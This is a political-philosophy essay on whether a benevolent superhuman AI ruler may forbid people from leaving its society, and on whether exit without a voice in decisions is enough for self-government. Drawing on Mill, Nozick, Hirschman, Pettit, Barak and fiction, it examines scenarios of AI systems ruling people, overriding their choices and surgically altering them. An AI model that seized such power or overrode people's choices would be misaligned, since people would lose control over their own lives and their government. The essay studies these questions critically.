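A defender of closing the exit can imagine a ruler that lets the carpenter climb mountains, complain and refuse her medicine, and forbids only a permanent move to a much worse life. She can then begin her argument with what the ruler knows, without having to defend brain surgery or secret demotions.

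In ordinary politics, the main weakness of attempts to protect people from themselves is ignorance. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), thought the strongest argument against public interference in purely personal conduct was that the public would probably interfere wrongly, and in the wrong place. Officials know little about the lives they regulate and have prejudices of their own. A kind and far more capable AI would, by assumption, lack those faults. It might be able to tell the carpenter how likely she is to regret leaving, and it would be right more often than she would.

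The loss may also be very large. Many countries fine drivers who refuse to wear a seat belt. Suppose, with invented figures, that refusing adds one chance in a thousand of losing forty years of life, which shortens the driver's life by about two weeks on average. The Culture let Linter leave, and if he gave up a lifespan of 350 years there for a human one of eighty, he was certain to lose 270 years.

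People already accept a good deal of protection from their own choices. Governments require prescriptions for dangerous drugs, make workers save for old age and give customers a few days to cancel some contracts. If a legislature may do this based on fairly crude statistics, it is hard to see why a much better informed ruler may not prevent a much larger loss. Calvin also tells Byerley that humanity never had any real say in its future, because it was always at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces it did not understand. Her argument has some force, but a drought, unlike a closed exit, is not a deliberate policy of keeping people where they are.

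In *Against Autonomy: Justifying Coercive Paternalism* (2013), the philosopher Sarah Conly defends compulsion by existing governments. Drawing on psychological research, she argues that people regularly choose bad means to their own ends. They underestimate their own risks, for example, and give the present too much weight against the future. Since warnings and gentle encouragement often fail, she would have governments ban cigarettes outright. She would allow a ban only if it prevents something that really conflicts with the person's own long-term ends, works, does more good than harm, and is the most efficient way to get the result.

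Conly's conditions would sometimes justify stopping a person at the border. For example, a man might want above all to see his grandchildren grow up, but be leaving because he wrongly believes that the doctors outside are just as good. If explaining the facts to him does not help, stopping him serves his own purpose. The carpenter, however, wants a part in common decisions, knows what she would lose by leaving, and cannot get what she wants by staying. Conly argues that a government may correct people's choice of means, but a ruler that detained the carpenter would be correcting her ends.

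A ruler might avoid this problem by describing the carpenter's real goal more broadly. If it decides that she really wants a happy life, it can treat almost any decision to leave as a mistake about how to get one. Conly writes about governments that voters can replace, and those voters can repeal a ban based on a bad guess about what people want, but the carpenter has no such remedy against her ruler.

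### What Mill would and would not forbid

Mill held that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others, but he made an exception that seems to help the case for closing the exit. He thought that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because the seller uses his freedom once to give up all later use of it, and the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be "free not to be free". If society may refuse to recognise that irreversible choice, perhaps the ruler may refuse to recognise Linter's.

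The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Mill's objection would apply even to a slave with a kind and generous master. Linter in Paris can still choose his work, lodgings and friends, so he has kept the freedom Mill wanted to protect. A person who submits to a ruler that will never let her go is much closer to Mill's slave. A generation that accepted a perfect machine on those terms would be making the kind of bargain Mill thought void, and making it for its children too.

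The ruler is also partly responsible for how permanent the loss is, as the *Arbitrary*'s Mind was in Linter's case. A ruler that worried about rash departures could stay in touch with those who left and offer the carpenter at sixty what she had declined at forty. Death and some illnesses would still be irreversible, but Mill was willing to let adults run risks of that kind. He thought an officer may seize a man who is about to cross a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the officer should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child or too disturbed or distracted to think.

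Short delays are easier to justify than permanent bans. In 1978 the psychologist Richard Seiden published a study of 515 people who had been stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge. About 94 per cent were still alive or had died of natural causes, which suggests that for most of them the crisis had passed. A ruler could reasonably cite such findings to justify making the carpenter wait some months, but not to justify holding someone who gives the same calm answer every year.

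Mill's exceptions to his principle give defenders of closure a more troubling argument. He excluded children and also whole peoples he regarded as backward, for whom he thought despotism legitimate if it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. A mind far above the human level might put everyone in that category. But Mill meant the exception to end once people could improve through free and equal discussion, and he believed the nations he was writing for had reached that point long before. People do not lose that ability when a more intelligent mind appears.

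### A life of one's own

Mill offers an objection even if the ruler really does know which life would go better for the carpenter. He wrote that when a person has a tolerable amount of common sense and experience, his own way of laying out his existence is best "because it is his own mode", whether or not it is best in itself. Someone who agrees can accept every forecast the machine makes and still deny that the carpenter would be better off if it made her stay.

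The strength of this objection depends on how choosing a life helps make it good. If choice is one ingredient among several, the ruler can weigh it against the others. Linter's choice of his own life might count for a great deal, but still for less than 270 extra years. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin rejected this additive view in lectures around 1990. He held that nothing makes a person's life better unless she endorses it. If Linter sees no value in extra centuries as a Culture citizen, they would add nothing to his life, and the ruler would have no benefit to weigh against his choice.

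Defenders of closing the exit can answer that people may come to approve of it later. Some people whose parents made them practise the piano are glad of it at thirty, and the carpenter may be glad at two hundred that the border was shut. Dworkin argued that later approval counts only if the method used to get it left the person able to reflect on the change. By that standard, Sledge's contentment after the operation does not count. Approval that a ruler wins by argument alone is harder to judge.

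Dworkin's view seems too strong as a general rule. An antibiotic does a man good even if he took it unwillingly and never comes to think it mattered. The additive picture fits such cases better, and a defender of closure needs it. But it still requires the ruler to give real weight to the carpenter's choice. The humanoids give it almost none, because their orders are to prevent harm and don't tell them to count unwanted protection as a harm. A ruler that gave his choice proper weight would probably let far more people go, including most who understood what they were giving up.

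Even then, the carpenter could leave only if the ruler's calculation favoured letting her go. Her wish to leave would be one quantity in that calculation, much as Caroline's contracts remain in force by a margin of 1.06 to 1. People who think that a life should be one's own usually mean that the person's decision settles the matter, at least when she is informed and calm. For such an adult, her own good does not seem a strong enough reason to close the exit permanently. The harm that leavers might do to others is a separate reason and may sometimes be a better one.

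### Amodei on opting out

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between closing the exit and not minding who uses it. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on the good that powerful AI could do, Amodei (2024) worries about people who refuse its benefits, as some now refuse vaccines. He is writing about people who refuse useful technologies without leaving their society, not about an AI that governs. He fears a vicious circle in which those least able to make good decisions refuse the tools that would help them decide better, and the gap between them and everyone else would keep widening until it created a "dystopian underclass".

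Amodei calls this problem difficult because "I don't think it is ethically okay to coerce people". He hopes that better scientific understanding will persuade those who refuse, perhaps with help from AI. He also takes comfort from history, arguing that most people eventually adopt new technology when they can choose as individuals. The technologies that really get held back, such as nuclear power, tend in his view to depend on collective political decisions.

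Amodei states his objection to coercion without arguing for it, and a paternalist could cite his vicious circle against him. If refusing AI makes people worse at judging whether to refuse it, patience may not work. But the history he relies on suggests that most refusers will come round and the underclass will be small. If so, the case for compulsion is weak even by the paternalist's own reckoning. The essay closes with Gurgeh's victory in *The Player of Games*, and Amodei's tolerance of refusal fits his description of the Culture's values as a winning strategy.

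Amodei's later essays deal with coercion mostly as a question for governments. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026 and described by Fortune (2026) as a 20,000-word warning, he says that state action on AI risks can "coerce unwilling actors who are skeptical of these risks". He concedes that the sceptics may be right and asks for rules that impose the least burden necessary. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello, while AI advances quickly.

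In his 2026 warning, Amodei also considers a danger opposite to the one that worried him in 2024. He asks whether AI systems might end up watching people's every move and telling them what to do and say, leaving them with good lives but no freedom or pride in what they have accomplished. The description fits Underhill's situation, but Amodei's people could get there by accepting one helpful suggestion after another, without being coerced.

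## The case that a right to leave is enough

People who accept one helpful suggestion after another may end up with a machine running their lives. Those who think an open exit is enough would say the machine has a right to govern these people as long as they could still leave, because by staying they accept its terms, whatever anyone else thinks of the arrangement. This view doesn't require anyone to work out which life would be best for the carpenter, which is where the case for closing the exit ran into trouble. Its defenders also argue that open exits would weed out bad societies.

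### Nozick's imagined worlds

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument about how a right to leave weeds out societies in *A Framework for Utopia*, the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his opening thought experiment, a person can create and enter any world, with any inhabitants, by imagining it. Everyone in that world has the same power, so they can stay or imagine a world they like better and move there, and so can the inhabitants of each new world. Many worlds would empty almost at once, and Nozick asks what the lasting ones would be like.

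Nozick calls a world stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another lasting world that they would rather live in. A world that everyone may leave for one they prefer is an "association". A world that forbids some of its people to emigrate is an "east-berlin", after the city where the East German government built its wall in 1961. Prime Intellect's universe is an east-berlin, because Caroline can have almost any world she asks for, but not one outside Prime Intellect's control.

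Nozick does not let the creator of a world describe its inhabitants in a way that he knows will make them prefer that world. Otherwise the creator could imagine people who want nothing more than to live there, and they would stay even if he enslaved them. A ruler who shapes its subjects' tastes and then points out that they never leave is doing something similar, and if Jacobs is right about the Culture's language, the Minds come uncomfortably close to this.

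Under that rule, no absolute monarch could exploit everyone else in a stable world, because the others would all be better off in a copy of it without him. More generally, no group in a stable world could make all its members better off by seceding. Economists call the set of arrangements that meet this condition the core.

### Three people in a valley

In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Cleo can farm together or apart, there is empty land next door, and moving costs nothing. Each would harvest 10 sacks of grain a year alone. Ana and Ben together would harvest 36, Ana and Cleo 32, and Ben and Cleo 28. All three together would harvest 48.

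Ana founds the community and claims 30 sacks, leaving 9 each for Ben and Cleo. Ben and Cleo can harvest 28 by themselves, so they leave and take 14 each, and Ana is left with 10. She invites them back and offers equal shares of 16. But Ana and Ben now receive 32 between them and could harvest 36 without Cleo, so each of them would gain by leaving her behind.

Only one division lasts, with 20 sacks for Ana, 16 for Ben and 12 for Cleo. Each pair then receives exactly what it could harvest by itself, so no pair gains by leaving. If anyone's share rises, the other two together get less than they could harvest as a pair, and they leave.

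These shares are also what each person adds to the harvest. Without Cleo the other two would bring in 36 sacks instead of 48, so she adds 12, and the same subtraction gives 16 for Ben and 20 for Ana. Nozick thinks competition produces this result. No community will admit Cleo if she takes more than she adds. If a community that would gain 12 sacks from her offers only 8, another that would gain as much can offer 9, and the bidding continues until she gets all 12, just as rival employers would bid up a worker's pay. He concludes that everyone in a stable association receives their marginal contribution. Communities can share by some other rule, such as equal division, but only if every member accepts it, since a dissenter can go elsewhere.

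The example's neat result depends on its figures. If all three together harvested 60 sacks and the pairs harvested the same as before, the three marginal contributions would add up to 84, more than there is to share. Many divisions would be stable, and the three would have to bargain over them. If instead every pair could harvest 36 and the three together 48, no division would be stable, because some pair could always do better by leaving. Nozick calls his argument intuitive, offers no formal proof, and admits that his conditions do not guarantee that a stable community exists.

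A weaker result, that nobody can take out more than they add, holds whenever a stable division exists. This protects subjects against a ruler who lives off them. It does much less to restrain a ruler who takes nothing from them, and it looks like a poor bargain for people who contribute nothing the ruler needs.

### From worlds to communities

Real people cannot imagine their neighbours into existence. The nearest equivalent is what Nozick calls the framework, a society with many communities that people can found, join if the members accept them, and leave. He lists ways it falls short of the imagined version. There may be too few like-minded people to fill the community someone wants, communities interfere with each other, and moving takes money and information. Some communities will also try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives.

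He still prefers the framework to any single plan for a good society. He thinks people differ too much for one plan to suit them all, and asks which one community would be best for Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Yogi Berra and the Buddha. Even if there were one best society, he doubts that anyone could design it in advance. He would rather let people try many societies and abandon the ones they dislike.

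Nozick doubts that people can plan for beings as complex as themselves, so a far more capable AI weakens the argument about design but not the argument about differences. If people need different communities, a superhuman planner would also provide many of them, and letting people move might still be the simplest way to find out who belonged where.

Communities inside the framework can be as strict as their members like. They may ban books or regulate sex, and a kibbutz may require anyone who opts out of its equal shares to leave. By the same reasoning, a village could choose to be ruled by Williamson's humanoids, and outsiders would have no grounds to interfere as long as the humanoids let people leave.

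Nozick thinks a nation, unlike a small community, should let its people opt out of many of its requirements without moving away. Members of a small community cannot avoid meeting someone who will not conform, and they may own the land together. Neither is true of a nation. He also remarks that friends of liberty never thought America's existence excused Tsarist Russia. He thinks telling a newcomer not to join has more force than telling someone to leave a place where she has spent much of her life. He suggests that people who join a community could have a contract that compensates them if its character later changes.

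Nozick's argument therefore supports rule by an AI much more strongly in a village than on a whole planet. He would expect an AI that rules a planet to let people opt out without leaving, as well as to let them leave. He also thinks the only legitimate state is a minimal one, which protects people from force, theft and fraud and enforces their contracts. The claim that an open border makes any government legitimate goes further than he did.

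### Kukathas's islands

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas comes closer to saying that exit is enough. His *Can a Liberal Society Tolerate Illiberal Elements?* (2001) starts from the premise that when people disagree about what is good or right, it is wrong to force one side to accept the other's view. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he compares a free society to a sea with many small islands, each an association that runs its own affairs. Norton (2021) explains in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* that an association sets rules and can enforce them on its members, and those who will not comply leave or are excluded. Norton adds that this freedom is valuable even to people who have no interest in freedom, because it lets them live by beliefs they may never have chosen.

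Suppose ten thousand people decide, after careful thought, that a machine governs better than they do, and they move to an island where it makes every common decision. Kukathas's principle would protect them from neighbours who find the arrangement undignified. It would equally protect the carpenter if she and some friends wanted an island where people chose the sites for new towns.

The harder question is how closely anyone should check that the islanders are there by choice. *Two Constructions of Libertarianism* (Kukathas 2009) contrasts a "Union of Liberty", which requires every community to meet rigorous standards of voluntariness, with a "Federation of Liberty", which does not. Kukathas thinks libertarians have to choose between them, and he leans towards the Federation because the Union could end up under a strong authority with little respect for dissenting moral traditions.

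An AI would make this choice more pressing because it could carry out the checks. It could interview every monk in every monastery each spring, test whether he understood the alternatives, and close any house that failed. Few monks would welcome this, and every monastery would then need the AI's approval to exist. Yet without some checking, people will stay in communities they are afraid to leave. Baccarini and Perhat share Kukathas's aim of protecting freedom of conscience but argue in *Living According to Conscience* that his theory does not protect it adequately. A woman who stays in a strict community because her family is there may have to act against her beliefs every day, even though no one is stopping her from leaving.

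### An AI in the wizard's place

In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines a wizard who reveals an unknown archipelago and gives a free ship to any group large enough to found a self-supporting colony. Conservatives, social justice activists and dieters all found their own colonies, and the dieters ban leaving open boxes of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge. Some colonies hold elections, while others have absolute monarchs. The wizard does not want to rule, but he reluctantly helps to set up a central authority called UniGov.

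UniGov stops the islands from invading each other, damaging each other's climate, and broadcasting to islands that do not want to listen. Its most important task is to make sure people can leave. It keeps embassies where anyone can ask for a free ticket out, and it teaches every child about the other islands. Its capital admits anyone who has nowhere else to go.

A superhuman AI could easily replace both the wizard and UniGov. It could build the ships and the houses at the destination, measure each island's emissions and fly out anyone who asked to leave. Alexander's UniGov needs taxes and soldiers, and its officials would have loyalties of their own. An AI that grew its own food and defended the islands with drones could do without most of that. Alexander has UniGov burn any city that coerces people into staying, and one hopes that a benevolent AI would find another way to protect the right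 to leave.

The carpenter would do fairly well in this archipelago. She could found an island with no machine in charge and vote with her neighbours on every new town, but she would have no vote on the emissions limit or the rules about war. Those are among the archipelago's main common decisions, so an AI that made them would be a ruler, though a far less intrusive one than Tegmark's dictator. *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*, a critique that a reader posted on the forum LessWrong, complains that the islanders pay taxes to a government in which they have no say. It also asks who would staff and check UniGov, but putting an AI in charge would solve only the staffing problem.

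The AI's powers could also grow. Alexander himself argues that once a government may act against indirect harms, every faction finds an indirect harm in whatever it dislikes. UniGov has to decide which of an island's activities harm other islands, and the list could become long. That list would probably include trying to build another superintelligence.

Alexander also doubts that people would use their exits. Americans can buy a fairly cheap passport or drive to any of fifty states with different laws, but few move for political reasons. Property, friends, family and jobs keep them where they are. He still thinks moving somewhat closer to the archipelago would be good, though he does not regard it as a practical plan.

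### Splitting instead of arguing

Some real societies have made leaving nearly as easy as it is in these thought experiments. *Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman, 1978) collects anthropologists' accounts of stateless peoples who dealt with many quarrels by moving apart. Among the Nambikuara of central Brazil, families joined another band if their chief was too demanding or could not find them enough food, so a band's membership might be unrecognisable within months. The Kayapó, also of central Brazil, sometimes fought a formal duel that could involve the whole village, after which the losers left out of shame. The Mbuti of the central African rainforest moved camp every month or so and used the move to separate people who were not getting on.

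Hirschman connects these habits with the absence of any large central authority. A chief whose followers can leave within a month finds it hard to become a king, so the defenders of exit seem to be right on this point. But open land alone did not limit rulers' power. Hirschman notes that where lords already controlled labourers, empty land nearby may have encouraged slavery, presumably because the lords had to stop their workers from leaving.

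He also found that where people can easily walk away from a dispute, they are unlikely to develop political ways of settling it, and the habit of leaving reinforces itself. This is a problem for people who secede in order to govern themselves. If half the people on the carpenter's island leave each time they lose a vote, those who remain get little practice at living with decisions they opposed. The LessWrong critique predicts that the islands would keep splitting until each held one or two people. This is probably too pessimistic, since the Nambikuara still lived in bands, and people need company and help with the harvest.

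In Europe before the First World War, by contrast, millions of people emigrated, many of them discontented, while many of the countries they left extended the vote. Hirschman suggests that emigration may have made this reform safer, because so many potential rebels had gone overseas. Exit may thus have reduced militant protest while making room for quieter forms of voice, such as voting.

Modern states have worried more when too many people left. In the late 1950s Ireland was losing about fifteen people in every thousand each year, and its parliament adopted a national economic plan to encourage people to stay. East Germany had a similar problem and built the Berlin Wall. Hirschman concludes that a state cannot survive if people can leave with almost no difficulty and routinely do so whenever they are dissatisfied.

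An AI that needed no taxpayers or soldiers would not have to fear people leaving. Unlike any human government, it could remove nearly every obstacle to leaving without endangering itself. But because it would not depend on its residents, it could also ignore their departures.

### Whoever stays, agrees

Plato's *Crito* contains a famous early statement of the idea that people agree to a government by staying. Socrates is in prison awaiting execution, and he refuses his friend Crito's offer to arrange an escape. He imagines the laws of Athens telling him that any citizen who has grown up and seen how the city works may take his property and go wherever he pleases, and that one who stays has agreed, by his conduct, to obey. The laws point out that Socrates, at seventy, has hardly ever left Athens except on military service. He has praised the laws of Sparta and Crete without moving to either,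 and he could have proposed exile at his trial.

The imagined laws also allow Socrates to persuade them that they are wrong. An Athenian citizen could speak and vote in the assembly, so Socrates had agreed to obey a city whose decisions he could help to change. Someone who thinks a right to leave is enough has to make the argument work without that influence over decisions.

David Hume attacked the argument in his essay "Of the Original Contract" (1748). He asked whether a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages is really free to leave his country. Hume wrote that one might as well say a man accepts a captain's authority by remaining on a ship, "though he was carried on board while asleep" and would drown if he left. He added that staying can express consent only if a person believes the matter depends on his choice, and most people think they were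 born owing obedience. He also noted that if a group sailed off to settle an empty country, their prince would still claim them as subjects.

The best answer accepts all this but changes the example so that the ship puts into port every week, and the man is woken, told where he is, and offered the fare home and a job ashore. If he is still aboard a year later, it no longer matters much that he was asleep when the ship sailed. A benevolent AI could do the same for Hume's peasant by translating for him, paying for the journey and letting him come back if he hated it. Hume thought the truest tacit consent came from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its government and laws. A native with this help and the freedom to return would be in nearly the same position.

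The man would also need to know that someone was asking for his consent. The American philosopher A. John Simmons, writing in the 1970s, described a chairman who proposes moving a meeting and asks whether anyone objects. The members' silence counts as consent because they understand the question, have time to answer, can object easily and lose little if they do. Simmons did not think that merely living in a country meets these conditions. But an AI could ask every adult once a year whether they want to stay under its rule, and give a ticket to anyone who says no.

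People must also be able to go somewhere that the AI does not rule. In Tegmark's dictatorship, people can move between sectors, but the same AI rules all of them. An AI that governed the whole Earth could meet this condition only by letting groups secede and then leaving them alone.

### What staying shows

Suppose that all these conditions hold and the carpenter stays. Nozick's model would suggest that she thinks no other society would be better for her. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, a study of Nozick's chapter, points out that this follows only if moving involves no expense or trouble and nobody forces her to stay. Otherwise she may stay in a society she thinks second best because the better one is not worth the trouble of moving, some of which would remain even if her ticket were free.

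People also stay for reasons that have nothing to do with the government. Hirschman recalled that when he first lived in Colombia, people explained puzzling things by saying it was a very odd country, and they clearly enjoyed understanding it. He thought knowing how to get around in a complicated society helps keep people there, since they cannot take the knowledge with them. The carpenter might stay because she knows every timber yard in the district and likes having lunch with her sister, and not because of the AI.

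By staying, a resident would still show that she had compared the society as a whole with the others open to her and preferred it, even with an AI in charge. People often accept obligations this way, as when someone takes a job for the pay despite disliking the manager. If leaving were easy and the AI had asked her plainly whether she wanted to stay, she could hardly complain that it ruled her without her permission. Few governments today have that kind of permission from the people born under them.

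The passenger would not have agreed with any particular decision, and she would have no part in making the next one. Only she can withdraw her consent, and she can stop obeying the captain by going ashore. Every other passenger can do the same, but even if all of them wanted a different captain, leaving would not give them control of the ship.

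## The case that self-government requires a say

People who think self-government requires a say accept that the freedom to go ashore protects a passenger, but deny that it gives her any share in ruling.

The same disagreement comes up over ordinary jobs. The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has argued that democracy protects the independence of the governed better than authoritarian rule does, in a workplace as much as in a state. Econlib's *Exit and Voice* (2012), a blog post written in reply, argues that exit already protects workers' independence, since anyone who dislikes how Wal-Mart treats its staff can work for Costco instead. A shop worker who made this move might well get better treatment, but she would have no more say in running Costco than she had in running Wal-Mart.

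Those who think self-government requires a say disagree about what having a say means. Aristotle thought citizens should take turns in office, democratic theorists since Rousseau have wanted people to make their laws together, and the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit wants nobody to have a master. A society run by a benevolent AI could meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

### Taking turns at ruling

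In *Politics*, Aristotle defines a citizen as someone who shares in judging cases and in holding office. He counts membership of a jury or the assembly as a kind of office, and thinks it ridiculous to say that people with that much power do not govern. Living in a place is not enough to make someone a citizen, because resident foreigners and slaves live there too. The right to go to court is not enough either, because a treaty may give it to a foreigner. On this definition, a city where an AI judged every case and held every office would have no citizens, even if it were perfectly safe and its courts were flawless.

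Aristotle thinks equals should take turns holding office. He describes an older practice in which each man served his turn looking after others' interests, and then somebody else looked after his. He also thinks people learn to govern by obeying, much as a cavalry general learns by serving under another general. The carpenter would therefore need, besides a vote, a real chance of sitting on the council that chooses the site of the new town, and then of living under a council of her neighbours. A ruler who never steps down takes that chance from everyone, however good the ruler is. Aristotle writes that if the good always hold office, everybody else goes without honour, and that rule by the one best man is worse because it leaves more people without it.

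Aristotle would have excluded the carpenter, because he thought the best state would refuse citizenship to manual workers. He believed their way of life left no room for virtue. Modern readers can reject this prejudice and keep his argument for taking turns, which doesn't depend on it.

It is harder to drop Aristotle's exception for a person whose virtue and political ability are beyond comparison with everyone else's. He says such a person would be like a "God among men", and that asking him to take turns ruling would be like claiming to rule over Zeus. He concludes that everyone should joyfully obey such a person as king for life. Misaki Inoue's 2026 workshop paper, *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, applies Aristotle's classification of governments, which goes by how many people rule and for whose benefit, to possible futures with advanced AI. Inoue puts a single superintelligence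 that takes human welfare into account under monarchy, one of the good forms. That seems a fair use of the classification, but it leaves out Aristotle's worry about the people whom a permanent ruler shuts out.

Someone who accepts the exception can still deny that it applies to the carpenter's society. Her neighbours are still one another's equals even if a machine is far more capable than they are, so they could go on taking turns governing and give the machine a subordinate job. Aristotle reports the view that even the best men should only be guardians and ministers of the law. He also wanted a king to have enough force to overpower a few individuals, but less than the people as a whole. Williamson's humanoids, Prime Intellect and Banks's Minds would all exceed that limit.

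Aristotle's other defence of ordinary people's judgement is less useful here. He argued that many people together can judge better than one wise man, just as a feast to which many contribute is better than a dinner paid for by one person. But a machine that has learned from millions of people might have their combined judgement by itself. Aristotle also observed that the person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder does. This is still true when the builder is a machine, though a good machine would ask the residents what they thought and might not need a vote.

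### Making the laws together

Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that people subject to laws ought to make them, and that obeying a law one has made oneself is freedom. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas later updated the idea, arguing that citizens should be able to see themselves as makers of the laws they must obey. They can share in making laws without holding office, but they need an equal vote and a fair chance to argue beforehand. The American political scientist Robert Dahl added that they must also control the agenda. People have a much smaller part in making the law if they can only accept or reject what a machine proposes than if they can put the machine's own position to a vote.

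Rousseau imagined a figure quite like a benevolent AI. His lawgiver has a superior intelligence that understands every human passion and feels none of them, and Rousseau says it would take gods to give people laws. Yet the lawgiver can only draft laws. He has no right to enact them, and the people cannot give him that right even if they want to. On this view, an AI could write the carpenter's entire legal code, and she and her neighbours would still be its authors if they adopted it and could amend it. Rousseau also let the people appoint others to carry out the laws, provided they could dismiss them, and an AI could do that work on the same terms.

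Emigrating does not give a person a part in making the laws. A defender of the right to leave can reply that voting hardly does either, since one vote among millions almost never decides anything, while moving reliably changes the laws a person lives under.

Nozick made the point with a story in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, in the chapter before he presents his framework of communities. A slave's brutal master becomes kinder, then lets his slaves work wherever they like if they send him three-sevenths of their wages. Next he lets the 10,000 other slaves vote on what everyone must do and pay. Eventually they count the first slave's vote too, though it matters only if theirs are tied. Nozick asks at which step the man stopped being a slave.

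A democrat can answer that a vote is valuable even if it rarely decides the outcome. One juror seldom changes the verdict alone, but the twelve jurors reach it together and nobody else does. By the end of the story, any two voters have equal power over each other, unlike the master and his slaves. Deciding together doesn't rule out a majority treating a voter badly. The answer also assumes that the master has given up his power for good, because the voters would still be his slaves if he could cancel any vote whose result he disliked.

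### The kind master

Pettit's account of freedom begins with that leftover power. He told Persuasion, an online magazine, that for the Romans, having a master made a person unfree, and that their standard image was a slave whose master is kind and gentle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a master who could whip his slaves on a whim but mostly leaves them alone. Pettit and other republicans, as philosophers in this tradition call themselves, think these slaves are not free at all, though they would have a good deal of freedom if it meant only that nobody interferes.

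In a 1996 article, Pettit defined domination as the capacity to interfere with impunity and at will in certain of another person's choices. A master has that capacity even if he never uses it. Someone can also interfere without dominating. In Pettit's example, a man who drinks too much gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells her to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice. If she refuses when he begs for it that evening, she interferes with him, but on his instructions, and he can have the key back the next day.

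Part of the republican case against a kind ruler is that dependence changes people. The political theorist Robert Taylor, in *Exit Left* (2017), writes that people subject to arbitrary power flatter the powerful or, worse, sincerely adopt their masters' views. Underhill's cheerful assurances to the humanoids are flattery, and Sledge's contentment after his operation is an extreme case of adopting the masters' views.

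A government also interferes with people, by taxing and policing them, so Pettit asks how it could do this without becoming their master. He sets three conditions. Each citizen must have a comparable share in controlling the government. The control must not depend on the government's willingness to go along with it. And it must be strong enough that people can attribute an unwelcome decision to bad luck. Suppose the carpenter's town puts the new rubbish dump at the end of her street. If she and her neighbours helped control the process, she can see the result as bad luck, since the dump had to go somewhere. If an official was free to put it wherever he liked, he would still have power over her even if he chose well.

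The second condition is the hardest for an AI to meet. It might carry out every popular vote, but if it does so only because it approves of popular votes, the people's control depends on its willingness. Permanently fixing the AI's good character does not remove this dependence if the AI has to make judgments. Its defender may answer that such a machine has no whims, so being under its power is more like living beside a river than having a master, but that is true only of a machine that applies a simple rule. Prime Intellect could not break its Three Laws, yet Caroline's contracts depended on its opinion of her hobby, and that opinion changed. The drinker's friend also had a good character, but the drinker was free because he had given her the instructions and could change them.

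### Barak's objection to a single ruler

Boaz Barak's essay *All Watched Over* (July 2026) makes the objection to kind rulers directly political. Barak, a computer scientist with ties to Harvard and OpenAI, took his title from a 1967 Richard Brautigan poem about people living under "machines of loving grace", a line Amodei had already used for his own essay. Amodei suggested there, with considerable uncertainty, that AI systems might one day hand out resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in people. Barak thinks this would put AI systems in the role of parents and humans in the role of children, and that such a parent looks rather close to a benevolent dictator.

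Barak points out that the Californian hackers who loved the poem wanted small, cheap computers that would spread power around. He admits that AI is instead moving towards ever larger data centres and that concentrated power could be the default, but he thinks people can choose otherwise. He concludes that "no one entity should be in charge" and that a model's personality, however good, is never a substitute for democracy. He thinks the United States has lasted 250 years because of its checks and balances, since not all its presidents were saints or geniuses.

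Barak takes the risks of AI seriously, but he distrusts people who would use them to justify putting a good AI, or a careful company, in control. He compares them with officials who cited real Soviet spies in the McCarthy period, and real terrorists in Edward Snowden's time, to justify limits on liberty that he thinks were not worth it. He also doubts that a central power would later give up control, and compares this with revolutions that end in authoritarian rule.

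This argument is strong for real AI, because nobody can be sure that a powerful machine is as good as it seems. It is weaker against fictional rulers, because a novelist can stipulate that a ruler is a saint and a genius. The American example then no longer applies, since checks and balances exist to cope with leaders who are neither. Pettit's argument still applies, because he objects to having any master, whatever the master's character.

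Barak also combines two demands, that power be spread out and that it be under democratic control. Achieving one would not automatically bring the other. Several AIs could check one another without giving people any say, as the rival Minds in *Excession* did when they worked against a war that the citizens had never discussed. Or a country could own a single powerful AI and control it completely through its parliament.

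### Warren and Taylor on exit

In *Voting with Your Feet*, the political theorist Mark Warren (2011) defends a right to leave, even though he starts from the premise that democracy means including people in the collective decisions that may affect them. Having a voice takes time, education and organisation, and in a large society people who lack these often stay silent. For them, a right to leave can be an effective form of power that takes little effort. A mother who would never speak at a school meeting can move her child to another school, particularly if the state pays the fees. Warren wants the state to build such choices into its services so that poor people have them too.

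Warren's case is persuasive where there is a choice of schools, clinics, parties or associations, but he doubts that moving can protect people from the state. Under a single AI, a mother might find that the same system runs every school in reach, so that changing schools changes little besides the building and the classmates. Warren's argument would still support letting her choose among teachers and timetables, and letting people leave any church, club or party they disliked. An AI could also reduce the problem that makes exit attractive to him, because it could ask every shy parent what she thought with almost no effort on her part. She would then have been heard, but she would still need some power over the decision to count as included in making it.

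Taylor goes further than Warren. He accepts Pettit's ideal of freedom and argues that exit can often deliver it without voice. In his version of the cupboard story, many people offer to look after keys, at various prices, and the drinker can switch whenever one proves unreliable. The drinker hardly needs to give instructions, because bad key-holders lose their customers.

Taylor applies this to towns using the economist Charles Tiebout's 1956 model, in which fully informed residents move without expense or difficulty among many towns with different taxes and services. If the police in one town harass black residents, or an official demands bribes, people leave and take their taxes with them. In the ideal case, nobody can interfere at will and get away with it. Taylor adds that moving gives each person a kind of control that voting cannot, since she can switch governments without persuading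 anyone else.

Real societies don't fully match the model, but Taylor offers two kinds of evidence that it still partly applies. The economist Wallace Oates found in 1969 that New Jersey towns had higher house prices where local taxes paid for better schools, as one would expect if families shop around for towns. And when African Americans moved out of the segregated South in large numbers, some southern authorities cracked down on lynching and improved schools to keep cheap labour. The house prices show that families with money compare towns, but not that nobody dominates those families. The migration is more relevant, but Taylor concedes that votes and court rulings did most to end such oppression.

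Taylor considers Nozick's and Kukathas's right to leave purely formal and, unlike them, would pay for people to move. He proposes relocation vouchers for the poor, better information about jobs and schools, and welfare benefits that people can take with them. An AI with ample resources could provide all of this to the carpenter more easily than any government.

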